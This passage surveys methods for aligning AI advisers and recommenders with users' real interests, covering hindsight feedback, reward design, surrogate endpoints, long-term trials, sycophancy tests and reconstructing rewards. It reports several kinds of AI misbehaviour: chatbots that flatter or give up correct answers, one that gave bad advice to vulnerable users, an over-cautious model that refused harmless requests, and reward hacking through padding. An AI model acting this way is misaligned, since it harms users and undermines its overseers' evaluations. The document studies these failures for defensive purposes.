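Liang and colleagues trained small Llama models to advise on shopping, restaurants and courses. A larger model played the users and chose one conversation from each pair, supplying 10,000 training comparisons for each task. In the shopping task, a customer with one requirement chose among three products. The true utility was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying something unsuitable. For a suitable purchase, it was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. The table shows one set of results, with satisfaction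 on a scale from −1 to 1.

| Feedback used in training | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After an outcome simulated by a 70-billion-parameter model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After an outcome simulated by the chatbot's own 7-billion-parameter model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Training on immediate feedback produced almost perfect ratings but left customers worse off than if they had bought nothing. The weaker simulator gave most of the improvement that the stronger one did.

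The team then recruited 200 people to shop with a chatbot trained in one of the two ways. Participants rated the chatbot from 1 to 5, learned whether their purchase met the requirement, and rated the chatbot again. Buyers could also return the product, and the researchers counted a return as regret.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
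| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that collected only the first rating would have seen almost no difference between the two chatbots.

This is good evidence that the timing of feedback matters, though the task suited the method. The researchers told participants what to look for, so a single fact settled whether a purchase was right. Participants who bought nothing received no further information, so the second rating could not reveal a good purchase they had missed.

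Slower consequences need a longer simulation. Liang and colleagues show that stopping after N steps can distort the comparison between two policies by at most

γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ),

where γ is the discount factor. Suppose each step is a week, γ is 0.9 and the weekly reward can vary by 1. Ignoring everything after week 10 can then distort the comparison by up to 3.1 points, and ignoring everything after week 50 by up to 0.05. Simulating a television's resolution is easy, but simulating a year of Maria's knee is not.

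Hindsight feedback is also hard to interpret when the advice has changed what people want, because they then judge the advice by their new preferences. If a system has turned Bob into a conspiracy theorist, he would approve of it no matter how long it waited to ask him.

### Learning from written replies

Users who write a complaint often explain what went wrong, which a thumbs-down can't show. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, train directly on such messages, without raters or a reward model. Their method relies on the fact that a chatbot can usually improve its answer after reading the user's objection.

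After a user replies, the method gives the model the original conversation again, this time with the user's reply included as a hint. It then compares how likely each word of the original response is with and without the hint:

A = ln(probability with the hint / probability without it).

Training makes words with a positive A more likely and words with a negative A less likely. Suppose a user asks for a yes or no, the chatbot says yes but adds a sentence of explanation, and the user complains that they wanted one word. If the complaint reduces the probability of starting that extra sentence from 50% to 2%, A is ln(0.02/0.50), or about −3.2. The probability of "yes" stays the same, so training doesn't change it, whereas a thumbs-down would have counted against the whole response.

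The team trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on about 14,000 real conversations. One version used conversations that other researchers had selected because they showed signs of user feedback, and another used a random sample. The scores below are percentages.

| Benchmark | Before | Selected conversations | Random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval (general helpfulness) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
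| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| ArenaHard (mathematics and coding) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| ArenaHard (creative writing) | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |

The gains are small, but they cost companies little because the training data are messages they already hold. The gains also depend on the model. A smaller version of Qwen gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval and lost 1.2 on mathematics and coding. Training this smaller model only to imitate the responses in the selected conversations halved its AlpacaEval score, from 37.9 to 18.9. The benefit therefore came from the users' replies rather than the responses they were replying to.

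The method can also adapt a model to one person. After the model had 50 exchanges with a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, a judge preferred it to the original more than 85% of the time. When the researchers reversed the user's preferences after 250 exchanges, the model soon adapted to the new ones.

This speed is a risk as well as a benefit. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, under idealised assumptions, the method maximises the reward of whoever is replying, so it has no protection against a user who is mistaken or manipulative. They warn that the method alone can't distinguish benign feedback from adversarial feedback. Sycophancy is an obvious danger, since Sharma and colleagues found that chatbots often abandon a correct answer when a user doubts it. If a model becomes less likely to give the correct answer after reading the user's doubt, this training will make it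 less likely to give that answer next time, even before anybody objects. None of the benchmarks in the table measures this effect.

Replies also come only from people who continue the conversation, so the model gets no feedback on its last response in each conversation, whether the user left satisfied or gave up. Some replies do report real consequences, such as an error message from code the user has just run. But users usually learn how advice about a job or a marriage turned out long after the conversation has ended.

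### Separating impulse from reflection

The length of a visit can't show whether impulse or reflection kept somebody watching, as Kleinberg and colleagues found. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, look instead at when people come back. They assume that a visit can bring someone back in two ways. A moreish visit creates an urge to return that fades quickly, and a useful visit gives a reason to return that lasts longer. The rate of return at time t is

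λ(t) = μ + Σ [α₁β₁e^(−β₁s) + α₂β₂e^(−β₂s)],

where the sum runs over past visits and s is the time since each one. The base rate μ covers visits that have nothing to do with earlier ones. α₁ is the average number of extra visits that a visit triggers through impulse, α₂ is the number it triggers through usefulness, and β₁ and β₂ are the speeds at which the two effects fade, with β₁ larger than β₂.

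Take β₁ = 4 and β₂ = 1 per day, the values in the paper's simulations, and compare a moreish visit with a useful one:

| | Moreish visit (α₁ = 0.4, α₂ = 0.1) | Useful visit (α₁ = 0.1, α₂ = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Extra visits triggered in total | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Added rate of return straight afterwards | 1.70 per day | 0.80 per day |
| Added rate of return one day later | 0.07 per day | 0.15 per day |

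A company that only counts return visits would score a moreish visit and a useful one equally. Timing distinguishes them, because the moreish visit brings people back within hours and the useful one over several days. A recommender can estimate α₁ and α₂ for different kinds of content and then rank items by usefulness alone.

Agarwal and colleagues prove that enough data will separate the two effects if they fade at different speeds and the content is sufficiently varied. The proof also assumes that what the platform shows does not depend on when the user visited before. Real recommenders break this assumption whenever they adjust a feed to someone's recent habits.

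All the evidence comes from simulated users whose behaviour followed the model exactly. In these simulations, ranking by estimated usefulness achieved the highest possible value, while ranking by engagement achieved about half of that even when impulse and usefulness conflicted only slightly. When both effects faded at the same speed, the estimates of what the user found useful were very inaccurate. The test of fading speeds used about a million visits by one simulated user. Someone who opened an app ten times a day would take 280 years to make that many visits, so a real platform would have to pool data from similar people.

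Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that they do not model long-term addiction, in which people keep returning regardless of their experience. Their model treats lasting return visits as a sign of usefulness, but an addicted user would also keep returning, as would someone who opens an app every morning out of routine. The method replaces the assumption that people choose what is good for them with the assumption that impulses fade faster than reasons. This new assumption seems more plausible for a celebrity quiz than for gambling.

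### Pinterest's longer-term rewards

Pinterest, the image-sharing site, has put longer-term rewards into a live product. Its researchers studied people who had visited on at most one day a week. About 4% of them became regular users, and the researchers examined what they did just before the change. Saving images and exploring related ones predicted the change. Users who skimmed many categories were less likely to become regular, after the researchers adjusted for how much each person had seen. The model's predictions were only modestly accurate. Given one user who became regular and one who did not, it scored the first higher 65–70% of the time.

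The team turned these findings into rewards, including a penalty for images that users open and abandon within a second. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* reports that the penalty's first launch improved the home feed's overall figures, but over a longer measurement less active users engaged less and returned less often. A quick exit meant something different for these users, so the team shortened the threshold for them to half a second. In a month-long test of this change, visits with at least one meaningful action rose by 0.16% and total time by 0.35%, and the trends were positive for both less active and more active users. Users also hid and reported fewer images.

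The drop in hidden and reported images is a small sign that people liked the result. Otherwise, Pinterest judged its longer-term rewards by activity, time and return visits. These rewards may well predict future engagement better than clicks do, but they bring a system closer to people's interests only if future engagement does. The researchers rely on correlations to link deeper actions to longer sessions, and longer sessions to faster returns. Return visits may also fail to reflect people's interests, since someone who has found the right kitchen tiles may have no reason to come back.

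### Weighted sums and constraints

Developers who distrust any single signal often add several together. Pinterest ranks each image by a weighted sum of predictions,

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …,

and sets the weights so that immediate engagement stays level while retention improves. As with Meta's mix of hearts, helpfulness and safety, a large enough gain on one measure can then make up for a loss on another.

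Suppose the coach's developers can now measure both health benefit and distress. One unit of distress should cancel one unit of benefit, but they mistakenly give distress a weight of only 0.3. They could instead maximise health benefit among suggestions that cause no more than 1 unit of distress.

| Suggestion | Health benefit | Distress | Weighted sum | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-minute stretch | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | Yes |
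| Walk, plain suggestion | 4.0 | 0 | 4.0 | Yes |
| Walk, accurate explanation | 6.0 | 0 | 6.0 | Yes |
| Walk, alarming message | 9.5 | 8 | 7.1 | No |

The weighted sum favours the alarm, whose true net benefit is only 1.5. The constraint rules it out, so the coach gives Maria the explanation instead.

Any weight above 0.44 would have led to the same choice, but the developers would have to find such a weight, and the minimum changes with the options. If a walk were worth 20 instead of 10, they would need a weight above 0.88, while the limit of 1 would still work. A limit also reflects a different judgement about what matters. Even in a perfectly weighted sum, an alarm that caused less distress, but still more than the limit, could score higher than the explanation. Developers who think a coach should not frighten people for a slightly better result therefore need a constraint.

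A constraint can block something worth doing. For example, a message that persuades a user with chest pain to call an ambulance might save a life, but the limit would forbid it if it caused 2 units of distress. Developers can write exceptions only for cases they think of.

The limit's effect also depends on whether it applies to each person or to the average. If average distress must stay below 1, the coach can send the alarm to 12% of its users, because 0.12 × 8 is 0.96. It would gain most by choosing the users whose compliance rises most, which brings back the problem of targeting. A constraint also limits only the harm that developers measure, so the alarm could satisfy it if frightened users don't report their distress.

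### Treating the reward as evidence

Constraints require developers to foresee what might go wrong. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) try to protect people from things the designers forgot. In their example, a designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass. She tests it on maps of grass and dirt and never thinks of lava. A robot that takes her reward literally has no reason to avoid lava.

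Their method treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, and interprets it in the light of the situations she had in mind. It assumes that

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × V),

where V is the average true reward earned in the test situations by a robot that follows the written reward, and β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. A true reward that penalises lava and one that ignores it give the same V on maps without lava. The designer's choice therefore says nothing about which is right, and the robot should consider both.

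The same reasoning applies to a coach whose developers reward health benefit and forget distress. If they tested it only on suggestions that a nurse might make, none of them alarming, their tests leave open whether an alarm is bad, neutral or good in itself. Suppose the coach considers three equally likely values:

| Value of an alarm in itself | Walk with an alarm | Plain walk |
|---|---|---|
| −8 | 1.5 | 4.0 |
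| 0 | 9.5 | 4.0 |
| +8 | 17.5 | 4.0 |
| Average | 9.5 | 4.0 |
| Worst case | 1.5 | 4.0 |

If the coach is uncertain about the reward but maximises the average, it still sends the alarm, just as it would if it took the written reward literally. It becomes cautious only if it also avoids risk, for example by choosing the option with the best worst case. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used this rule in their simulations, and their robots reliably avoided lava when they had a sensor for each type of terrain. Robots with only raw sensor readings also avoided it, although the designer had provided no way of recognising lava. The method did worse when the designer based the reward on a classifier that sorted all terrain into the familiar types, which made it harder for the robot to infer which rewards fitted the designer's choice and how uncertain to be about them.

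A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid valuable things it hasn't seen before, such as a pot of gold. The researchers suggest that it should ask the designer instead. The method also requires a lot of computation, because the robot has to work out what behaviour each candidate reward would have produced.

Even then, the method protects people only against gaps in what the designers tested. If the coach's developers had included alarms in their tests and overlooked the distress, the method would treat their reward as evidence that alarms are fine. It assumes that designers' mistakes are random, but a team that cares about compliance figures may make the same mistake every time. It also can't recover a true reward that is missing from the candidates it considers.

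### Asking people what they want

A designer writes a reward once, but a user can keep supplying information. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe this as a game between a person and a robot. Both receive the same reward,

r(s, a_H, a_R; θ),

which depends on the situation s, the person's action a_H, the robot's action a_R and the person's goals θ. Only the person knows θ at the start. The robot has to learn θ in order to earn the reward, and *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) points out that the person also has a reason to act informatively, because a better-informed robot is more helpful.

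Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people act as if nobody were learning from them. The 2016 paper proves that behaving this way is not always best in the game. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a simulated kitchen where the person sometimes waits instead of picking up an ingredient. Waiting would waste time for someone cooking alone, but picking up the ingredient could mislead the robot about the recipe. Pairs that communicated this way did better than pairs in which the robot used the ordinary method. The paper adds that such solutions are still far from handling the real world.

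To see why uncertainty leads the coach to ask questions, suppose it has to choose between running and swimming for Maria. It estimates a 60% chance that her knee is healthy.

| | Knee sound (60%) | Knee worn (40%) | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggest running | 10 | −5 | 4.0 |
| Suggest swimming | 2 | 8 | 4.4 |
| Ask first, then choose | 10 − 1 | 8 − 1 | 8.2 |

Asking Maria a question lowers her reward by 1 unit, for the time and patience it takes, but it is clearly worth it. If the coach were already 99% sure that her knee was sound, running would be worth 9.85 and asking 8.98, so it would not ask. Cursor's Composer asked too many questions because asking let it avoid the risk of a bad edit. The coach, by contrast, asks only when it helps Maria, because her own reward includes both the time and patience a question takes and the value of the answer.

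The main objection is that these results depend on the human model. The game assumes that Maria knows θ, but she does not know that her knee is worn. If she says her knee is fine whether or not it is worn, and the coach treats her answer as reliable, the coach will become more confident and always suggest running. The expected benefit is then 4.0 − 1 = 3.0, compared with 4.4 if the coach had suggested swimming without asking.

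More data can make the system more certain of a mistake, as it can when people never saw some of the options. As the system loses its uncertainty, it also loses its reason to be cautious. Milli and Dragan found that a system that expects people to teach it can also misread those who don't.

Uncertainty is still useful despite this objection. A coach that allowed for a 40% chance that Maria didn't know she had a worn knee would give her answer less weight and might suggest a scan. But someone has to include that possibility in the model. A system's uncertainty protects people from errors that its designers allowed for in general terms, but much less from errors they never considered.

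### Which errors each correction addresses

| Correction | Error it addresses | Best evidence so far | Error it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight feedback | People judge advice before they know the result | Shopping experiment with 200 people | Slow harms, and judges whom the advice has changed |
| Written replies | A click does not explain what went wrong | Benchmark gains from real conversations | Mistaken or manipulative users |
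| Timing of return visits | Impulse looks like interest | Simulations that follow the model's own assumptions | Habit and addiction |
| Pinterest's rewards | Immediate clicks predict later use poorly | Tests on a live product | Later use may not benefit people |
| Constraints | Gains on one measure hide losses on another | Arithmetic, as in the coach's case | Harms that nobody measures |
| Inverse reward design | Designers forget something that was absent from their tests | Simulated robots | Blind spots within the tests |
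| Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning | The system acts on a guess when it could ask | Proofs and small simulations | People who don't know what is good for them |

The corrections with the strongest evidence deal with the simplest errors. A developer who can find out what happened to users should probably start by asking them again afterwards, because this requires no theory of impulse or list of possible goals. It also makes sense to add limits on known harms, since feedback about results does not stop a system from trading one person's distress for another's progress. KL penalties can be combined with any of these rewards, but they only limit how strongly the system optimises whatever reward the developers have chosen.

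A system's influence on what people want is the hardest error to correct with these methods, because later feedback, written replies and return visits all come from people the system may already have changed. Developers could add a constraint to limit such changes, but they would first have to measure the changes and decide which ones a good adviser could rightly cause.

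## Checking whether the system serves people

People who judge a trained system, such as product managers or outside auditors, usually start with the measurements its developers already collect. Training may have raised those measurements directly, so they also need an outcome that training did not use. For the health coach, this could be users' fitness after six months or their answers to an independent survey. Such outcomes are slow and expensive to collect, so evaluators need to know when a quicker measure can replace them. Medical statisticians have worked on this problem for decades, because drug trials often can't run long enough to count deaths.

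### When a proxy can stand in for an outcome

In medicine, a measure that stands in for the real outcome is called a surrogate. The statistician Ross Prentice proposed the best-known test for one in 1989. *Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events*, a paper on heart-disease trials, lists its four conditions:

- The treatment affects the outcome.
- The treatment affects the surrogate.
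- The outcome depends on the surrogate.
- The surrogate accounts for the treatment's whole effect on the outcome.

The fourth condition is the demanding one. If Y is the outcome, S the surrogate and Z the treatment, it requires

P(Y | S, Z) = P(Y | S),

so that among people with the same value of S, those who had the treatment do no better or worse than those who did not.

The coach's alarming message shows what can happen when this condition fails. The table uses the earlier numbers, in which a walk is worth 10 and the alarm causes 8 units of distress.

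| | Plain suggestion | Alarming message |
|---|---|---|
| Users who take the walk | 40% | 95% |
| Benefit to those who walk | 10 | 2 |
| Benefit to those who don't | 0 | −8 |
| Average benefit | 4.0 | 1.5 |

With either message, the benefit is 10 higher for users who walk than for users who don't, so walking is positively associated with benefit. The alarm also gets far more people to walk, yet it lowers the average benefit from 4.0 to 1.5. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves a surrogate that is positively associated with the outcome but makes the outcome itself worse.

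*Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* recounts the standard real example, drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. Patients with irregular heartbeats died more often, and the drugs made them less frequent, so regulators approved the drugs. A later trial enrolled patients whose heartbeats the drugs had already improved. Over an average of ten months, 56 of 730 patients taking two of the drugs died, compared with 22 of 725 taking a placebo.

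The paradox can also affect individuals. Suppose the alarm never stops anyone from walking. The 40% who would have walked anyway and the 5% who don't walk even with the alarm each lose 8, while the 55% who walk only because of the alarm each gain 2. The alarm therefore harms 45% of users, although it makes nobody walk less and walking harms nobody. *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (2017) proves that ruling out this kind of individual harm also rules out the paradox for the average.

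A checklist for reporting medical trials, *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, describes Prentice's criteria as conceptually important but of limited use in practice. To check the fourth condition, researchers need data on the real outcome, which they had hoped to avoid collecting. A surrogate may also meet the criteria for one treatment but not for another. The coach's follow rate might be a sound surrogate when the developers change the time of a reminder but a bad one when they change its tone.

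### Learning from past changes

Product teams often test a new model on a fixed set of prompts before any user sees it. These tests score responses, so there is no person for whom the team has both a test score and an outcome. In *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, a paper from Spotify, Schultzberg (2026) argues that the team should instead check whether past changes that raised the test score also raised the outcome in live experiments. Prentice's condition does not settle this, because it could hold perfectly within every past experiment while the link between score and outcome was positive in some and negative in others. A higher score would then not help to predict whether the next change will do good.

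Noise can hide a real relationship. Suppose that true changes in the test score explain 60% of the variation in true changes in the outcome. If 20% of the variation in the measured score changes is noise, and 50% of the variation in the measured outcome changes, the team will see only

0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 24%.

Schultzberg corrects for this by subtracting the known measurement error, then calculates how large a gain in the test score must be for the risk of a harmful launch to fall below a chosen limit.

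Testing more answers doesn't correct a biased AI judge. Suppose 63% of the old model's answers are good and 65% of the new model's are. The judge wrongly passes 5% of bad answers from either model. It passes 90% of the old model's good answers but only 87% of the new model's, perhaps because it gives higher scores to a familiar style. Overall, it passes 58.55% of the old model's answers and 58.30% of the new model's, so the better model appears slightly worse. A larger test would only make the team more confident in the wrong result. People would have to label a sample of answers from both models to reveal the bias.

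Schultzberg also tried the method on 183 headline experiments from the news site Upworthy. An AI judge scored how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, and the experiments measured clicks. Even after the correction, changes in clarity explained only about 2% of the variation in clicks. The method would have required a gain of 134 points on a 100-point scale, so every change would still have needed a live test. Requiring one was right given such a weak relationship, but the result is no argument against clear headlines, because a headline that lets readers skip the article may serve them better.

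A team that launches changes based on test scores alone stops learning whether those scores still predict live results. Schultzberg proposes running live experiments on a random sample of those launches.

### Predicting long-term effects

When an outcome takes months to appear, companies often use a surrogate index, which is a prediction of the long-term outcome from several short-term measures. Developers fit it to past users and apply it to a new experiment:

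estimated long-term effect = average index with the new version − average index with the old version.

Suppose the coach's records suggest that

fitness after six months = 20 + 3 × (walks per week) + 2 × (mood score),

with walks and mood measured in the first fortnight. If a new version adds 0.5 walks per week and lowers mood by 0.4, the index predicts a gain of 1.5 − 0.8 = 0.7.

This is correct only if the new version affects later fitness entirely through early walks and mood, and if the relationship in the old data still holds for the new users. The coach would break the first assumption if it kept sending alarms after the fortnight. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) notes that many experiments have this problem of continued exposure. The old data can also mislead, because people with more free time may both walk more and be fitter for other reasons. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based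 A/B Testing* (2026) points out that teams testing on AI-simulated users must also assume that the simulated reactions predict real short-term reactions.

In practice the index can work well for a company's own goals. *PROXIMA* (2026), a paper on auditing proxies, cites a study of 200 experiments at Netflix in which the index's predictions after 14 days agreed with results after 63 days 95% of the time. However, the 63-day results supported only 79% of the launches that the index recommended. Both figures can be true if most of the versions tested were not worth launching, because most of the agreement then comes from correctly ruling those versions out.

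*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts, most of them from online platforms. The experts agreed that effects seldom change direction over time, but listed changes to content quality as an exception. For example, Facebook took a random group of users and weakened the parts of their ranking that penalised low-quality posts. After a month these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active. The experts concluded that nothing replaces a well-run long-term experiment.

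Such exceptions matter a great deal here because training on user reactions often changes quality. These studies' long-term outcomes are also business measures, such as how many people use a service each day, so even a perfect forecast of them would not show whether users were better off.

### Harm that averages hide

Even an experiment with the right outcome can mislead if the team looks only at the mean. Suppose 98% of users gain 0.3 from a new version and 2% lose 10. The mean effect is

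0.98 × 0.3 − 0.02 × 10 = +0.094,

so the version appears to be a small improvement. Williams and colleagues' chatbot, which learned to give bad advice to only 2% of its users, could produce figures like these.

Reading conversations may not help much either. A random sample of 100 has an 87% chance of including at least one from an affected user (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). But if the harm appears in only one in twenty of those users' conversations, or one in 1,000 overall, the sample has only about a 10% chance of including it. A sample would need about 3,000 conversations to have a 95% chance, and the team would still have to recognise the harm. Targeted sampling is much more efficient. If the team can identify a tenth of users who include everyone affected, such as people who mention an addiction, about 300 conversations from that group would give the same 95% chance.

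The measured rate of harm also depends on whether replies or people are counted. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 people in Britain talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes, with a filter that caught potentially harmful replies. Reviewers judged 0.09% of replies potentially harmful. Without the filter, 22 participants, or 0.96%, would have received at least one. The rate per person was more than ten times the rate per reply after a single conversation, and regular users have many conversations.

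The same researchers checked whether individuals got worse. Roughly 6–8% of participants scored noticeably worse on short depression and anxiety questionnaires over the following two to three weeks. The rate was about the same among people who had only chatted about their hobbies, and without that comparison it would look alarming. A team therefore needs to compare the share of people who deteriorate under each version, as well as the averages.

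Testing many groups makes false alarms more likely. If a team tests 20 independent groups, none of them harmed, and each test has a 5% chance of a false positive, there is a 64% chance that at least one group will appear harmed. The sensible response is to repeat the test on new users from any group that appears harmed, and to hold the launch until the result is in.

### What longer trials have found

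Researchers have begun to run trials that last for weeks and measure effects on people's lives outside the conversation. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial by OpenAI and MIT in which 981 people were asked to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned participants to text or one of two voices, and to different kinds of topic. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use of it.

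On average, participants became slightly less lonely but socialised slightly less. Every group used a chatbot, so the researchers could not tell whether the chatbot or something else, such as the holidays, caused these changes. At equal levels of daily use, people who used a voice chatbot were less lonely and less dependent on it than people who typed. But voice also led people to spend more time with the chatbot, and heavier use was associated with worse results. Comparing people with equal use may therefore leave out part of the effect of voice.

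Later trials have better comparison groups. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, altered a model's internal activity to make it more or less inclined to befriend its users. Over four weeks, 2,028 people in Britain talked to one of these versions every weekday, and another 1,506 talked to one just once. In the first session, people rated the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. People also grew sadder about their conversations ending, especially with the friendlier versions. Four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to psychological or social health. A company that chose between these versions by first-session ratings would have overestimated the friendlier ones' later lead in engagement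 nearly threefold.

Luettgau and colleagues' trial measured both whether people followed a chatbot's advice and whether they were better off afterwards. About 76% of people who had discussed a personal problem later said they had followed the advice, compared with 60% of those who had talked about hobbies, but the first group's well-being was no better after two to three weeks. A developer who rewarded the chatbot when people followed its advice would have counted the personal conversations as a clear success.

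Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, measured an effect that would not appear in chat logs. For three weeks, 1,364 Americans either discussed personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or used no chatbot. Users of the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with real social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 among users of the neutral one, though they spent no less time with other people. The difference is small, and the researchers had registered this measure as exploratory. In a separate study of 500 people, 54.6% chose the sycophantic chatbot when they could try all three.

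Not every trial points towards harm. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a 21-day trial in which 183 people either talked to an AI companion or played word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and the word games were more habit-forming. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports a five-day trial at Google DeepMind with 992 people, in which repeated use changed how close people felt to a chatbot more than personalisation did. Without an unpersonalised version for comparison, the researchers might have attributed the change to personalisation.

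The longest of these trials ran for four weeks, and none compared models trained on different rewards. Instead, the researchers changed a chatbot's instructions, voice, memory or internal activity. Developers can already use the researchers' measures, but they would have to run a new trial to learn how training on thumbs-up clicks affects people.

### What sycophancy tests cover

Trials take weeks, so teams also need quick tests that they can run on every version. Several tests for sycophancy exist, but Ibrahim and colleagues point out that researchers use the word for quite different things:

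- agreeing with a false statement
- approving of what a user did in a conflict
- supporting a user's political views
- accepting the way a user has framed a question.

A model can pass one test for sycophancy and fail another. Someone who asks how to make a jealous partner apologise has stated nothing false, so a test for agreement with false claims would not detect a reply that takes the user's side. Noshin and colleagues describe a broader test, ELEPHANT, which compares models with people on five behaviours: emotional validation, moral approval, indirect language, indirect suggestions and acceptance of the user's framing. Some of these are often good manners, so a high score shows that a model is accommodating, but not that it gave bad advice.

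Noshin and colleagues also found that some users tested ChatGPT by pretending to be someone else. Developers could do this systematically by submitting the same dispute from each side. A model that tells both people they were right is agreeing with whoever is asking. Developers can run this test without knowing the correct answer, which makes it useful for personal advice.

Standard test prompts lack the personal cues that led the model to target vulnerable users in Williams and colleagues' experiment. Teams can partly fix this by adding such users' histories to the prompts and checking whether the answers get worse.

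### Reconstructing what a model learned to pursue

All of these tests look for problems that somebody has thought of. Another approach is to infer from a model's behaviour what its training rewarded. In Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, the researchers compare a model's responses before and after RLHF. If training used a KL penalty of strength τ and found the best policy, the change in a response's probability reveals its reward:

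r = τ × ln(probability after / probability before) + a constant for each prompt.

Suppose τ is 1, and training raises the probability of a flattering reply from 2% to 10% and lowers that of a candid one from 10% to 5%. The flattering reply's reward is then higher by ln 5 − ln 0.5, or about 2.3.

A chatbot has too many possible responses for anyone to do this one by one. Beigi and colleagues therefore train a separate network to pick out the trained model's response when it is mixed with four from the original model. They use the network's scores as the reconstructed reward. They then split each score into parts that people can label, using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into simpler features. They flag the features that contribute unusually heavily to the score on known examples of reward hacking.

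They tested the method on small models trained with five known reward models. The rank correlation between the reconstructed and true rewards was between 0.81 and 0.89, and both rewards ranked pairs of responses in the same order 84–88% of the time. In a case where training had favoured long answers, the flagged features included restatement, needless caveats and padding with lists. When comparing a hacked response with a normal one, the method scored the hacked one as more suspicious 86–91% of the time, compared with 58–79% for simpler indicators such as length. Penalising the flagged features in a model that had become too cautious reduced its refusal rate on harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%.

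This could help an auditor who has access to both versions of a model but not to the reward. It requires about 100 to 500 labelled examples of hacking, so it works best for problems that people already recognise. Different rewards can also produce the same behaviour, as Beigi and colleagues acknowledge. Even a perfect reconstruction of the coach's reward would show only that the reward favours compliance, and somebody would still have to notice that compliance is the wrong goal.

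### Checks in order

The checks that need the fewest resources come first, because if a system fails one, the team can skip the rest. Teams should set the limits before they see any results, or they will be tempted to explain away a bad one.

1. Compare past changes in the reward with changes in an outcome that training did not use. Stop if the two are unrelated or move in opposite directions, or if there is no such outcome to compare.
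2. Score the new version on conversations from a source that training did not draw on. Stop if its advantage disappears there, or if its win rate passes a preset limit, such as the 65% that Meta adopted for its character chatbots.
3. Test for several kinds of sycophancy, submit disputes from both sides, and add the histories of vulnerable users. Stop if the new version is more likely than the old one to endorse a false belief or a harmful plan.
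4. Reconstruct the reward if both versions of the model are available. Stop if flattery, padding or false reassurance contributes heavily to high scores.
5. Have people use the system for several days and report anything odd. Stop if they raise a concern that nobody can explain, even when the other numbers are good. OpenAI's testers gave such a warning in April 2025, and the company launched anyway.
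6. Run a randomised trial against the current version and, where possible, against no system at all, with outcomes measured outside the product. Stop if the proxy improves while the outcome worsens, or if the trial is too small to rule out a harm that the team has decided it would not accept.
7. Compare how many people deteriorate under each version, overall and in the groups most at risk. Stop if a group does worse and a repeat test on new users confirms it.
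8. Launch to a fraction of users, keep a random group on the old version for months, and audit random samples of conversations. Stop the expansion and restore the old version if the new users' outcomes fall behind, even if they use the product more.
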